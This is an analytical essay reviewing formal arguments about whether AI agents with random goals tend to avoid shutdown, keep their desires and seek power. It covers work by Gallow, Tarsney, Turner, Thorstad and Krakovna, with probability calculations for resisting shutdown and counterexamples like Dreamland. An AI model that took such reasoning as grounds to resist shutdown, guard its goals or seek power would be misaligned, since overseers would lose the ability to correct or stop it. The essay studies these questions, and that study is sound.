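Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. In a one-off decision, an act must beat every rival to be best, and it beats any given rival with a probability of one half, so no act can be best with a probability above one half. Gallow also proves that with n acts available, each is best with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

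Within those limits, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of a gamble is an average over its possible results, and averages of random numbers tend to fall near the middle, so an act with a certain result is more often the best option and also more often the worst. If values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for a certain result and 0.5 for four equally likely results. Given a choice between one act with a certain result and two such four-result gambles, Sia picks the certain result about 40 per cent of the time and each gamble about 30 per cent. Gallow's illustration gives 38, 33 and 29 per cent for three acts with different spreads.

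The bias towards choices that leave less to chance may even favour shutdown. Gallow observes that if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, staying on may leave more to chance than shutting down.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose whichever it prefers. It therefore compares the better of two worlds with a third, in which it changes its desires and gets a. If the values of the three worlds are IID, Sia prefers to keep its desires two times out of three. Gallow accepts that Sia may therefore refuse to let anyone shut it down to change its desires.

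The remaining bias, towards choices that allow more choices later, is another form of the counting result. In one of Gallow's examples, each day brings a different prize, and Sia can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, one plan takes the first and nine wait. If the plans have IID values, waiting is the right first move nine times out of ten. If shutdown replaces the first prize, this probability is k/(k + 1) with k = 9.

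Gallow therefore accepts the arithmetic but denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival. His counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or play, with a one-in-six risk of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again.

If the game lasts at most ten rounds, Sia has eleven plans, one for each number of rounds it might play from zero to ten. Sia takes the safe option immediately in only one of them. If all eleven are equally likely to be best, Sia plays at least once with probability 10/11 and dies about 53 per cent of the time.

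The example works because Sia values being alive after three rounds independently of being alive after two. If Sia cared only about whether it ended up alive or dead, it would take the safe option whenever it preferred being alive, which happens half the time when its desires are drawn at random. In the roulette game, Sia must also risk death to get the extra choices, whereas the agent in the eight-state environment gets them by avoiding shutdown.

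Gallow mainly disputes the claim that a superintelligent agent would cause an existential catastrophe by default, and he finds the three biases too weak to support it. An act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. If someone asks him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't say either. Killing all humans might also leave the agent with fewer choices, since other agents keep forcing decisions on it. A plan to kill them might also leave a lot to chance, because its success would depend on how people responded.

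The point about unlikely acts is a weak objection to the shutdown result, where the bias can reach nine tenths or more, but a stronger objection to the step from avoiding shutdown to harming people. Thorstad likewise argues that shutdown avoidance is mostly a reply to the claim that people could simply switch off a dangerous system. It doesn't explain why the system would have dangerous aims.

One objection, raised in discussion of an early draft of Gallow's paper, is that the one-off model leaves out the main reason to expect instrumental convergence, which is that an agent can act now to improve its position later. The even odds between any two acts also hold between any two plans, but the question is usually about the first step. Sia is equally likely to prefer a plan that makes a million small changes to the world or one that improves its technology first and then makes 999,999 larger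 changes. Yet for almost all desires, the best of all available plans may still begin by improving technology. Similarly, in the game with ten prizes, any two plans are evenly matched, but nine of the ten begin by waiting.

The objection is right that the even odds leave open whether better technology resembles waiting for more prizes. That depends on the decision Sia faces. Better technology may make more plans possible, which counts in its favour, but it may also make their outcomes harder to predict, which counts against it. Gallow's results don't settle which effect is larger.

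### When power predicts a choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that most goals favour power. He drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time. His agent moves through a decision tree, making choices at some points and meeting chance events at others, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan for the tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power in positions where it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

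Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility. Its utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, as with exchangeable rewards, and rules out no range of utilities in advance. The probability that the agent is completely indifferent between outcomes is zero. Power counts as instrumentally convergent if random agents choosing between two positions tend to choose the more powerful one. Tarsney considers four ways of comparing positions.

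| Comparison | The more powerful position | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | offers every lottery the other does, and more | more than half the time |
| Interiority | extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | with probability 1 |
| Inclusion after relabelling | meets the inclusion test once some outcomes swap labels | at least half the time |
| Interiority after relabelling | meets the interiority test once some outcomes swap labels | more than half the time |

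Relabelling lets one compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the prediction. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. One path leads to them with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If the labels of the first two outcomes are swapped, the second path has every option the first has, plus one more. But agents who prefer the first outcome to the second take the first path, and agents with the opposite preference take the second. They split evenly, just as they would without the extra option.

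Survival does well on the more demanding comparisons. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so only one lottery is available to it. Tarsney supposes, with some idealisation, that a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing. The surviving agent then has that lottery available and usually many others.

This argument is closer to Omohundro's chess robot than to the counting theorem, because being off has no separate reward. If the agent cares about being off, it can no longer get the same outcome by staying on and doing nothing, and only the comparisons after relabelling apply. In the choice between shutdown and the right side of the eight-state environment, inclusion after relabelling guarantees only that an agent with randomly drawn rewards is at least as likely to go right as to shut down. The stronger result, a two-thirds chance of going right when there are two live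 options, comes from counting the outcomes directly.

Most real choices close off some options and open others, and then it may be impossible to say which position gives more power. Tarsney proves that no ranking can compare every pair of positions and also predict which one random agents will favour, unless we know more about the distribution of their utilities. With ten outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

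- In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and each of the other nine then has a probability of 1/9.
- In position B, the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, and each of the other nine then has a probability of 1/12.

An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers A, where it can avoid the bad outcome completely, to B, where it still faces a one-in-twelve chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, because its chance of getting that outcome is one in four there and one in nine in A. Even if every outcome is equally likely to be the exception, we can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

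Resisting shutdown may be a gamble, so comparing shutdown with staying on is less simple than it looks. Suppose an agent's attempt to resist succeeds with probability q, after which it can choose the better of two live options. If failure only means that it is shut down anyway, it loses nothing by trying. It therefore tries whenever either live option beats shutdown, however small q is, and with IID rewards that happens two times out of three.

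Suppose instead that failure leads to a separate outcome, such as deletion, with its own reward. If all the rewards are IID and uniform, the agent resists with probability 1/2 + q/6, which is about 52 per cent when q is 10 per cent. The probability stays above one half because, under these assumptions, the agent is no more likely to dislike deletion than shutdown. Tarsney leaves such calculations to later work. He expects the hard part to be justifying the probability distribution and the costs, and he adds that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be worrying enough.

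Power predicts choices best when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No position offers an expected utility maximiser much more than that, whatever it wants, so it may make large sacrifices or take large risks to get there if its alternatives leave it little influence. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the convergence result in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for nearly absolute power and seeking it is dangerous. The result is also weaker if agents can dislike power-seeking in itself, although someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power-seeking than to like it.

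### What divides the two sides

Tarsney says he has not argued that real agents' goals will be random or nearly random. Gallow's prize game and Tarsney's random agents still support the basic arithmetic that shutdown usually loses if the distribution over goals treats it like each of several live options. The two sides disagree about whether any defensible distribution over the goals that agents acquire treats shutdown this way.

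Developers know which tasks they reward, so they cannot rely on the usual defence of counting reward functions, which is that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to single out one outcome. An agent may learn to accept being switched off if its training includes shutdown requests, or to treat an interruption as a failure if training rewards only finished work. The true probability of shutdown could therefore be well above or well below 1/(k + 1), and finding out which requires evidence about training.

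## Whether shutdown is one state or many, and whether similar states share rewards

The probability of avoiding shutdown is k/(k + 1) when there are k live options and one shutdown state, so it depends on how the world is divided into states. If shutdown were split into twenty states, each with its own randomly drawn reward, it would have twenty chances of being the best outcome. A critic of the theorems can therefore lower this probability by replacing the shutdown state with many equally harmless ones.

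### The Dreamland Problem

Thorstad replaces shutdown in the eight-state environment with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Turner and colleagues' argument that most agents avoid shutdown also implies that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right. Turner and colleagues' theorem, which favours the right side over shutdown because the right side has more long-run outcomes, then favours Dreamland over either side.

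Removing L2 simplifies the arithmetic by leaving three live options (L1, R1 and R2). If the agent can stay in any of m Dreamland states, the same count that gives k/(k + 1) shows that an average-optimal agent with IID rewards enters Dreamland with probability m/(m + 3). This is 25 per cent when m is 1 (the ordinary shutdown state), 50 per cent when m is 3 and 90 per cent when m is 27. For any number of live options, the probability reaches 90 per cent when Dreamland has nine states per live option.

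### What the theorem requires of Dreamland

Turner and colleagues describe a long-run outcome by the share of time the agent spends in each state, such as all of it in R1, or half in L1 and half in L2. Their theorem about average-optimal agents compares two collections of such outcomes and requires two conditions. First, swapping some states in pairs must turn every outcome in the smaller collection into an outcome in the larger one. Second, any other outcome that could be best must spend no time in the states used by either collection.

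Dreamland meets the condition about other outcomes because every long-run outcome lies either in Dreamland or in one of the two rooms, meaning the pair of states on the left and the pair on the right. With L2 restored, Dreamland needs four states to meet the condition about swaps, one to exchange with each of L1, L2, R1 and R2. This is consistent with a direct calculation using IID uniform rewards, in which the agent enters Dreamland in 48.6 per cent of draws when Dreamland has three states and in 56.0 per cent when it has four. Three states are enough to hold a copy of either room, but a network that beats each room separately may still lose to the two together. Turner and colleagues give a similar warning about their pairwise comparisons.

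The swaps also require that the agent can stay in a Dreamland state. Thorstad says only that each state is one step from every other, not whether the agent can stay put. If it has to keep moving, its best policy is to alternate between the two highest-reward states. No swap turns staying in R1 forever into splitting time equally between two states, so the theorem doesn't apply. The table compares the versions where the agent can and can't stay put, for three live options and IID uniform rewards.

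| States in Dreamland | Enters if it can stay in a state | Enters if it must keep moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | – |
| 2 | 40% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 30.6% |
| 27 | 90% | 85.2% |

If Dreamland has two states and the agent must alternate between them, it is less attractive than an ordinary shutdown state, because the mean of two randomly drawn rewards is rarely higher than the best of three. With enough states, this disadvantage nearly disappears. Thorstad's example therefore satisfies the theorem only with a small addition, an action that lets the agent stay in its current state.

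A corollary in the same paper helps to explain how the theorem can favour both avoiding shutdown and entering Dreamland. Average-optimal agents tend not to end up in any given 1-cycle. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the exact centre of a room but, for most reward functions, won't settle there, although it may pass through. The same holds for each state in Dreamland. If Dreamland has 27 states and there are three options outside it, each Dreamland state is best in only one reward draw out of thirty, yet nine agents in ten end up in one of them. The corollary applies to individual states, so it shows that agents tend to avoid shutdown only if being off is a single state.

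### Two answers to the Dreamland Problem

Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad replies that the danger would then not be durable, because engineers could easily remove it by teaching their agents about Dreamland.

Defenders could also say that a sophisticated agent would see how similar the Dreamland states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer, but he thinks defenders who give it are giving up the counting argument. If a large network of states can replace the shutdown state without changing what the agent does, we can infer little about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from its being a single state.

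Dreamland is hard to believe in as a practical safety measure, because its effect would be too easy to achieve. Suppose a robot can leave each of thirty lights on its casing on or off as it shuts down, which gives it more than a billion ways of being shut down. If each had its own independent reward, a robot with a million live options would choose shutdown in 99.9 per cent of draws. A row of lights is unlikely to have that effect in practice, because hardly any goal a robot might plausibly acquire gives a separate value to each pattern of lights.

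This counts against assuming independent rewards, whether the assumption is used to argue that agents tend to shut down or that they tend to stay on. If a billion patterns of lights shouldn't count as a billion separate reasons to shut down, the same goes for a million live options that differ only in such details and are counted as reasons to stay on.

### Who decides how many states there are

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answers a related objection, which he says he once held, that the theorems depend on how an analyst happens to draw the model. According to this objection, what looks like one absorbing state could just as well be a million states that seem similar to us.

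Turner's answer starts from the fact that engineers building an agent must decide what it observes and which actions it can take. An agent that plays Pac-Man might observe the game screen and send numbered commands to the game. If what it sees next depends only on the current screen and its latest command, then these decisions and the rules of the game determine the MDP. The claim that death by the red ghost is really "5 googolplex" different states is therefore a claim about what the agent observes. Other people can check it, and it is false. It also implies that engineers could write reward functions that distinguish all those deaths. Turner accepts that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately.

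This is a good reply to a critic who merely redescribes the same shutdown state. It doesn't answer the Dreamland example, because Thorstad proposes to change the agent's environment. If engineers built the network and the agent could observe which part it was in, the MDP would contain those states. Turner's reply would then commit him to saying that most reward functions favour entering the network.

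In the comments on another copy of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, one reader objected that the subjective choice had only moved from the analyst who draws the model to the engineer who chooses what the agent observes. An engineer could give a Pac-Man agent just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Death and survival would then be one outcome each, so with IID rewards half of all agents would die.

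Turner replied that he wasn't claiming any single design is correct. To make a prediction, one considers each set of observations and actions that engineers might give the agent, decides how rewards would be distributed for each, and applies the theory. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference to the prediction in practice, but he did not claim this. Dreamland and the three-state Pac-Man show that the choice can make a large difference when every state gets an independent reward.

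A reader called ofer raised another difficulty. If the state includes a log of all the agent's actions, different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, even if the log affects nothing else. For example, an agent might press a button ten times, choosing left or right each time, and then stay in the final state. If it presses left first, it is shut down, and later presses change only the log. There are 1,024 possible logs, and 512 of them begin with shutdown. If each log has an independent reward, half of all agents choose shutdown, however many things a running agent could do.

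Turner objected that such a log is supernatural, because it records the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed. A security camera also keeps a record, but a dead agent can no longer affect what the camera sees. In ofer's view, an agent whose arms are locked in a box and can't influence anything outside is effectively dead, although it can still choose actions for the log to record. He also gave a more ordinary example, a sales chatbot whose state contains the whole conversation. If that includes messages the chatbot writes after the customer has closed the browser window, closing the window doesn't reduce its options. Turner agreed that most goals defined over such a state would not favour any particular behaviour.

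Turner's more important reply concerned rewards. Suppose rewards are IID in the original environment and someone then adds the log. If the agent has the same goals as before, its reward depends only on the original state, not on the log's contents. All copies of a state therefore have the same reward, so shutdown has the same probability as before. The probability changes only if every copy gets an independent reward, and Turner wrote that the goals we might want to give an agent are usually far more structured than that.

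Splitting a state therefore matters only when the copies have different rewards, though it can then matter a great deal. This resembles the answer to Dreamland that appealed to Thorstad, but it comes from a defender of the theorems. A structured goal that ignores the log may also ignore most of the differences between the things a running agent could do, in which case many of the agent's options share a reward and count as only a few.

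### The many deaths of Pac-Man

Pac-Man is a good test of Turner's rule because his papers use it as an example. Under the rule, death in Pac-Man is already many states. Turner and colleagues suppose that when a ghost kills the player, the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the maze, so the agent can see how it died. If ten pellets remained shortly before death, the final screen may show any combination of them still uneaten. That gives up to 1,024 different screens, even if the ghosts are always in the same places.

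The theorem still supports the paper's conclusion about immediate death. In the paper's example, Pac-Man dies at once if he goes left and reaches only one game-over screen, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left. But many of those outcomes are later game-over screens. Turner and Tadepalli accurately describe the agent as avoiding immediate death in order to reach a future terminal state, which may well be a later death with a higher reward.

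A smaller example shows the difference between avoiding shutdown now and avoiding it altogether. A robot can put the furniture in a room into any of three arrangements, and it can switch itself off at any time. Once it is off, the furniture stays as the robot left it. If the model includes the furniture, there are six long-run outcomes, because the robot can end up on or off with each arrangement. With IID rewards, the robot ends up off half the time, but it switches off immediately, leaving the furniture as it found it, only one time in six. If the model treats "off" as one state, the same robot in the same room has four long-run outcomes and ends up off a quarter of the time.

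Turner's rule doesn't clearly favour either model. It counts the states the agent can observe, and a robot that is off observes nothing, which suggests a single blank state. But if the robot's goal is about the furniture, different arrangements of the furniture should have different values even after the robot has shut down. In the exchange about the action log, ofer ran into the same problem when he asked how the environment's rules should work while the computer running the agent is down.

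An operator who wants an agent to stop when asked cares about immediate shutdown. In the furniture example, splitting the off state lowers the probability of immediate shutdown from one in four to one in six, because the extra off states give the robot reasons to finish something first. Dreamland avoids this effect because the agent can enter it at once and choose among its states afterwards.

### Rewards that rise and fall together

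Copies of a state count as one state if their rewards are identical and as separate states if their rewards are independent. Similar states would mostly fall in between, with rewards that tend to be high or low together. For example, an agent might choose between shutdown and three live options, with each reward normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

If every pair of rewards has the same positive correlation below 1, including the pairs that contain shutdown, shutdown is still best in 25 per cent of draws. Each reward is the sum of a part common to all four states and a part of its own. The common part raises or lowers every state's reward equally, so it can't affect which state is best, and the other parts are IID. These rewards are exchangeable, so the theorem applies to them exactly as it does to independent rewards.

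The result is different if the three live options are correlated with one another but not with shutdown. Call their correlation ρ (rho). Shutdown is best when its reward minus each live option's reward is positive for all three options. Each of these three differences has variance 2. Any two of them have covariance 1 + ρ, where the 1 comes from shutdown's reward, which appears in both, and the ρ from the two live options. The correlation between any two differences is therefore (1 + ρ)/2. The standard formula for the probability that three such normal variables are all positive then gives

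P(shutdown is best) = 1/8 + (3/4π) arcsin((1 + ρ)/2).

When ρ is 0, the arcsine is π/6 and the probability is 1/4. When ρ is 1, the arcsine is π/2 and the probability is 1/2, because three live options that always have the same reward are in effect one option.

Correlation removes Dreamland's advantage in the same way. The last column of the table gives the probability that the best outcome is in Dreamland when the rewards of its 27 states are correlated with one another and the rewards of the three live options are independent. The two middle values in that column are numerical approximations.

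| Correlation within the group | Shutdown against three correlated live options | 27 correlated Dreamland states against three independent live options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 32.7% | about 70% |
| 0.9 | 42.4% | about 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

Correlation also weakens the effect of adding live options. With 27 live options, shutdown is best in 3.6 per cent of draws if their rewards are independent, but in about 32 per cent if the rewards have a correlation of 0.9 with one another. With normal rewards and any correlation below 1, adding enough options will still bring the probability that shutdown is best as close to zero as one likes. However, reducing it to 10 per cent takes roughly 50 million live options at a correlation of 0.9, compared with nine if they are independent.

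Similar rewards don't always make shutdown more likely to be the best option. Suppose one of the three live options is to sit idle, and the agent values being idle nearly the same as being off. If those two rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and all the others are independent, shutdown is best in only 19.2 per cent of draws. As the correlation approaches 1, this share falls to one in six. An agent that likes being off usually likes being idle too, and about half of such agents like being idle slightly more.

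These figures weaken Thorstad's claim that defenders abandon the counting argument if they say an agent would value all the Dreamland states alike. If the agent did, Dreamland would be like a single shutdown state and would lose to three independent live options three times out of four. The counting argument still works as long as the agent cares about the differences between live options but not between ways of being off. Thorstad is right, though, that the number of states in the model can't establish this, because it is a claim about the agent's values. Defenders have to argue for it separately for each kind of agent.

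An agent that wants to prove one particular theorem may care a great deal which of a thousand calculations it carries out, but an agent that simply likes to be running may be nearly indifferent between them. In the second case, shutdown effectively has one alternative rather than a thousand.

### Rewards built from features

Rewards usually become correlated because they depend on features that several states share. Engineers don't write down a separate number for each of a trillion states. They reward things that the system can measure, such as points scored or software tests passed. In the simplest version, the reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features,

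R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …,

where f₁(s) records how much of the first feature the state has and w₁ is the weight on that feature. Two states with the same features must then have the same reward, whatever the weights.

If the feature weights are IID with mean zero, the correlation between the rewards of two states depends on how much their features overlap. For example, a coding agent might be able to finish a bug fix, run more tests or begin the next task. If each of these states has the feature "work gets done" and one feature of its own, in equal amounts, half of the variance in each reward comes from the shared feature, so the correlation between any two of the rewards is 0.5. If the weights are also normal, and the reward for shutdown is independent with the same variance, shutdown is best in 32.7 per cent of draws, compared with 25 per cent if all four rewards were independent.

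The counting argument can also work directly on features, by permuting their weights. Suppose that every Dreamland state has the single feature "asleep", while L1 is red, R1 is blue and R2 is green, so there are four weights. For any four different numbers, "asleep" has the highest weight in a quarter of the arrangements, so Dreamland wins a quarter of the time, however many states it has. If L1, R1 and R2 all had the single feature "awake", there would be only two weights, and Dreamland would win half the time.

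The theorem carries over only if the features respect the symmetry between the states. The original argument swaps states to turn each outcome that involves shutdown into one that doesn't. Some swap of features must have the same effect, so that swapping the states and then listing their features gives the same result as listing the features and then swapping those. When this holds, every set of weights that favours shutdown has a permuted version that favours staying on, and the counting works as before. Turner and Tadepalli also require permuted parameters to remain in the set under consideration. This condition is met because permuting the weights always gives another reward function built from the same features.

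The symmetry fails when shutdown has a value of zero for every feature. Suppose a machine's reward is a weighted sum of the heat and noise it makes. It can run a heater, which makes one unit of heat and no noise, or sound a horn, which makes one unit of noise and no heat. It can also shut down and make neither. If the weights are −1 for heat and −2 for noise, the heater yields −1, the horn −2 and shutdown 0, so the machine shuts down. Swapping the weights makes the heater worse than the horn, but shutdown is still best. If the weights are 3 and −5, the machine stays on to run the heater, and if they are swapped, it stays on to sound the horn.

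If both weights are negative, shutdown is best for every arrangement in the orbit, and if at least one is positive, staying on is best for every arrangement. No permutation turns a negative weight into a positive one, so the theorem implies nothing about this machine. Its behaviour depends on how likely the weights are to be positive. If each is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the other, shutdown is best a quarter of the time. With ten features and a non-shutdown option for each, it would be best about once in a thousand draws. If the features are mostly things that designers penalise, it could be best most of the time.

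Another way to give rewards structure is to assume that simple reward functions are more likely than complicated ones, as ofer suggested. Turner replied that the theory can be applied to such a distribution to find whatever tendencies it produces. But a reward function and its permutations are rarely equally simple. Suppose an environment has a hundred states and the agent is running in fifty of them. "One point for every step spent running" is a simple reward function. Its orbit has about 10²⁹ members, one for each way of choosing fifty states out of a hundred, and most of them reward a set of states that no short rule describes. A distribution that favours simple rewards gives nearly all of those members far less weight than the original. The share of the orbit for which avoiding shutdown is optimal is then a poor guide to the probability that an agent will avoid it.

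## How discounting and the duration of reward change the odds

Even if every state gets an independent reward, k/(k + 1) is the right probability only for an agent that doesn't discount later rewards. The shutdown result that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 concerns average-optimal agents, but an agent that discounts also cares about the rewards it gets along the way. It can usually start collecting the shutdown reward at the next step, while a live option may take many steps to reach, so that option's reward counts for less.

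### Live options at the end of a corridor

Suppose an agent can either shut down immediately or enter a corridor of L transit states, where it cannot stop. At the end of the corridor, it can enter any one of k non-shutdown states and stay there forever. All rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Write S for the reward of shutdown, M for the highest reward among the live options, and r₁ to r_L for the rewards in the corridor. The start state's reward is the same for both plans, so we can leave it out. Multiplying both returns by (1 − γ)/γ doesn't change which is larger. Shutdown is then worth S, and staying on is worth

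W = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−1)r_L) + γ^L M.

This is a weighted average. The corridor has a total weight of 1 − γ^L, and the best live option has the remaining γ^L. A uniform draw exceeds any given number w between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − w, so the probability that shutdown beats staying on is 1 minus the expected value of W. The corridor rewards average 1/2 and M averages k/(k + 1), which gives

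P(shutdown is optimal) = 1/2 − γ^L (k − 1)/(2(k + 1)).

Without a corridor, or as γ approaches 1, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/(k + 1). Otherwise, the corridor multiplies the live options' advantage by γ^L. When γ is 0.99, the advantage halves about every 69 steps. The table shows how often shutdown is optimal with 99 live options.

| Transit states | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
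|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 32.9% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 32.1% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.0% |

Adding more live options hardly changes these figures. With γ at 0.99 and 100 transit states, going from 99 live options to a million lowers the probability of shutdown only from 32.1 to 31.7 per cent. Having just two live options right next to the start gives almost the same probability, 33.3 per cent.

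The probability that shutdown is optimal never rises above one half in this example, but only because the rewards are uniform. At the start of a long corridor, the agent is in effect comparing one draw, the reward of shutdown, with the average of many. If high rewards are more common than low ones, a single draw exceeds that average more than half the time. For example, if each reward is the square root of a uniform draw, with 99 live options 500 steps away and γ at 0.99, shutdown is optimal in about 55 per cent of draws. These rewards are still IID, so discounting can make shutdown optimal in most draws even when the reward distribution has no bias towards it.

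Delay can also make shutdown optimal less often. If two live options are next to the start and shutdown can be reached only through 100 transit states, shutdown is optimal in 26 per cent of draws, down from 33.3 per cent.

In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened an earlier post and wrote that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man "only in the limit of farsightedness", meaning as the discount factor γ approaches 1. How close γ must be to 1 depends on how far away the live options are. With 99 live options behind 100 transit states, γ must exceed roughly 0.9991 to bring the probability of shutdown below 5 per cent.

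In the comments, Turner distinguished this kind of farsightedness from the ability to plan many steps ahead. His theorems assume that the agent can always work out the best plan, however long. He thought an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead might do well to gather power as a rule of thumb, because it can't yet see which options it will want. The corridor calculation does not cover such an agent.

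### A result for every discount rate

Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that discount, Proposition 6.9, but it demands more of the environment. It compares two actions available in the same state. For each plan that begins with one of these actions, we list the discounted number of visits the agent makes to every state. The proposition then requires two things:

1. Swapping some states in pairs turns every list available after the second action into a list available after the first.
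2. From its present state, the agent can get to the states that lie beyond either action only by taking one of the two, or an action equivalent to one of them.

If both conditions hold, at every discount rate the first action is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit as the second action is, ignoring ties.

The theorem about average reward ignores the route to a long-run outcome, but with discounting the routes have to match step for step. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* describes how the odds change with the discount factor γ. When γ is 0 and rewards are IID, no direction has an advantage in a deterministic environment, because only the next state matters. When γ is between 0 and 1, an agent is more likely to head for a part of the environment that offers strictly more options. When γ is 1, having more final states to choose from is enough, even if the paths to them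 don't match.

In the eight-state environment, going right passes the test against going left, because swapping L0 with R0, and L1 and L2 with the two states of the right-hand pair, turns every plan on the left into a plan on the right.

Going left fails the test against shutting down. With γ at 0.9, an agent that shuts down makes 9 discounted visits to the shutdown state after leaving Start. An agent that goes left and stays in L1 makes 0.9 visits to L0 and 8.1 to L1. Swapping states moves these numbers around without changing them, so no swap can turn a single 9 into a 0.9 and an 8.1. A match would require the agent to stay in L0, which it can't do. Going right also fails, because the agent has to pass through R0.

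In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad uses this proposition to rank the three moves for any discount rate. He ranks going right at least as high as going left, and going left at least as high as shutting down. He is correct about right and left, but the ranking of left and shutdown doesn't follow. It is false for the small orbit of reward functions that give one state a reward of 0 and the other seven a reward of 1. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the optimal first moves are as follows.

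| State with reward 0 | Optimal first moves |
|---|---|
| Start | left, right, shut down |
| L0 | right, shut down |
| L1 | right, shut down |
| L2 | left, right, shut down |
| R0 | left, shut down |
| R1 | left, right, shut down |
| R2 | left, right, shut down |
| Shutdown | left, right |

With one zero and seven ones, shutting down is optimal and going left is not in two of the eight cases, when the 0 is on L0 or L1. The reverse is true in only one case. With two zeros and six ones, shutting down beats even going right, by seven cases to six. But an agent that avoids shutdown can choose either side, and left and right together beat shutdown in both orbits, by one case to none with a single zero and by seven to two with two zeros.

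Thorstad's ranking holds for average-optimal agents. A zero on L0 no longer matters to them, so left and shutdown tie in the orbit with a single zero, and the average-reward theorem covers every other orbit. Thorstad explains in a footnote that he left out the average-reward corollary to keep the mathematics simple. The slip does not help his case against the theorems, since it overstates what they prove. His claim that a large Dreamland beats either room does hold at every discount rate if the agent can stay in a Dreamland state, because Dreamland contains copies of both the room and its entrance.

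Proposition 6.9 would apply to shutdown if the environment were slightly different. If the agent could stand still in L0, going left would include a copy of shutting down. The same would be true if shutting down took one extra step, for example to save files, because the route through the saving state would then match the route through L0. Since the proposition depends on details like these, it is a weak basis for a general claim about agents that discount.

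The corresponding claim about power is more robust. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the best return obtainable from state s, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the payment for a state that the agent is already in. From L0 the agent can move to L1 and stay, so the POWER of L0 is at least the average reward of L1, while the POWER of shutdown is exactly the average reward of shutdown. Swapping L1 and shutdown then shows that, for most distributions, L0 has at least as much POWER as shutdown at every discount rate.

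Going left takes the agent to a state with more power in this sense, but it may still be the worse move, because the agent has to collect the reward of L0 on the way and POWER does not include that reward. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous as γ approaches 1, so a strict advantage in POWER at γ = 1 persists for values of γ close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

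### Rewards that last and rewards that stop

In all these examples, the agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward forever. Krakovna and Kramar let the agent receive it only once, which changes the odds even when the counting argument doesn't apply.

Suppose shutdown pays S at each of the next n steps and then nothing, while each of k live options is one step away and pays for ever. Rewards are again IID and uniform between 0 and 1. After the same rescaling as before, shutdown is worth (1 − γⁿ)S and staying on is worth M. For a given S, all k live rewards fall below (1 − γⁿ)S with probability ((1 − γⁿ)S)^k. Averaging over S gives

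P(shutdown is optimal) = (1 − γⁿ)^k/(k + 1).

If shutdown gives reward forever, the numerator is 1 and the probability of shutdown depends only on the number of options. If it gives reward only once, the numerator is (1 − γ)^k. For γ = 0.9, the formula gives these probabilities of shutdown.

| Live options | Shutdown pays for ever | Shutdown pays for ten steps | Shutdown pays once |
|---|---|---|---|
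| 1 | 50% | 32.6% | 5% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 14.1% | 0.33% |
| 3 | 25% | 6.9% | 0.025% |

An agent choosing between one live option and one shutdown state shuts down with probability 50 per cent if both give their reward at every step. If shutdown gives its reward only once, the probability falls to (1 − γ)/2, which is 5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and lower for more patient agents. Neither side has more options, so the drop comes entirely from how long the reward lasts.

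With one live option, Krakovna and Kramar's theorem guarantees only that at least half of the relevant goals favour staying on, though in this example 95 per cent do. The guarantee depends on the number of live options and doesn't account for how much longer each one provides reward.

If the shutdown reward is received only once, a long corridor also becomes a reason to stay on, whereas it made shutdown attractive when that reward repeated forever. With 99 live options behind 100 transit states and γ at 0.99, the corridor's rewards alone have an average discounted total of about 32, counted from the first transit state, while shutting down yields at most 1.

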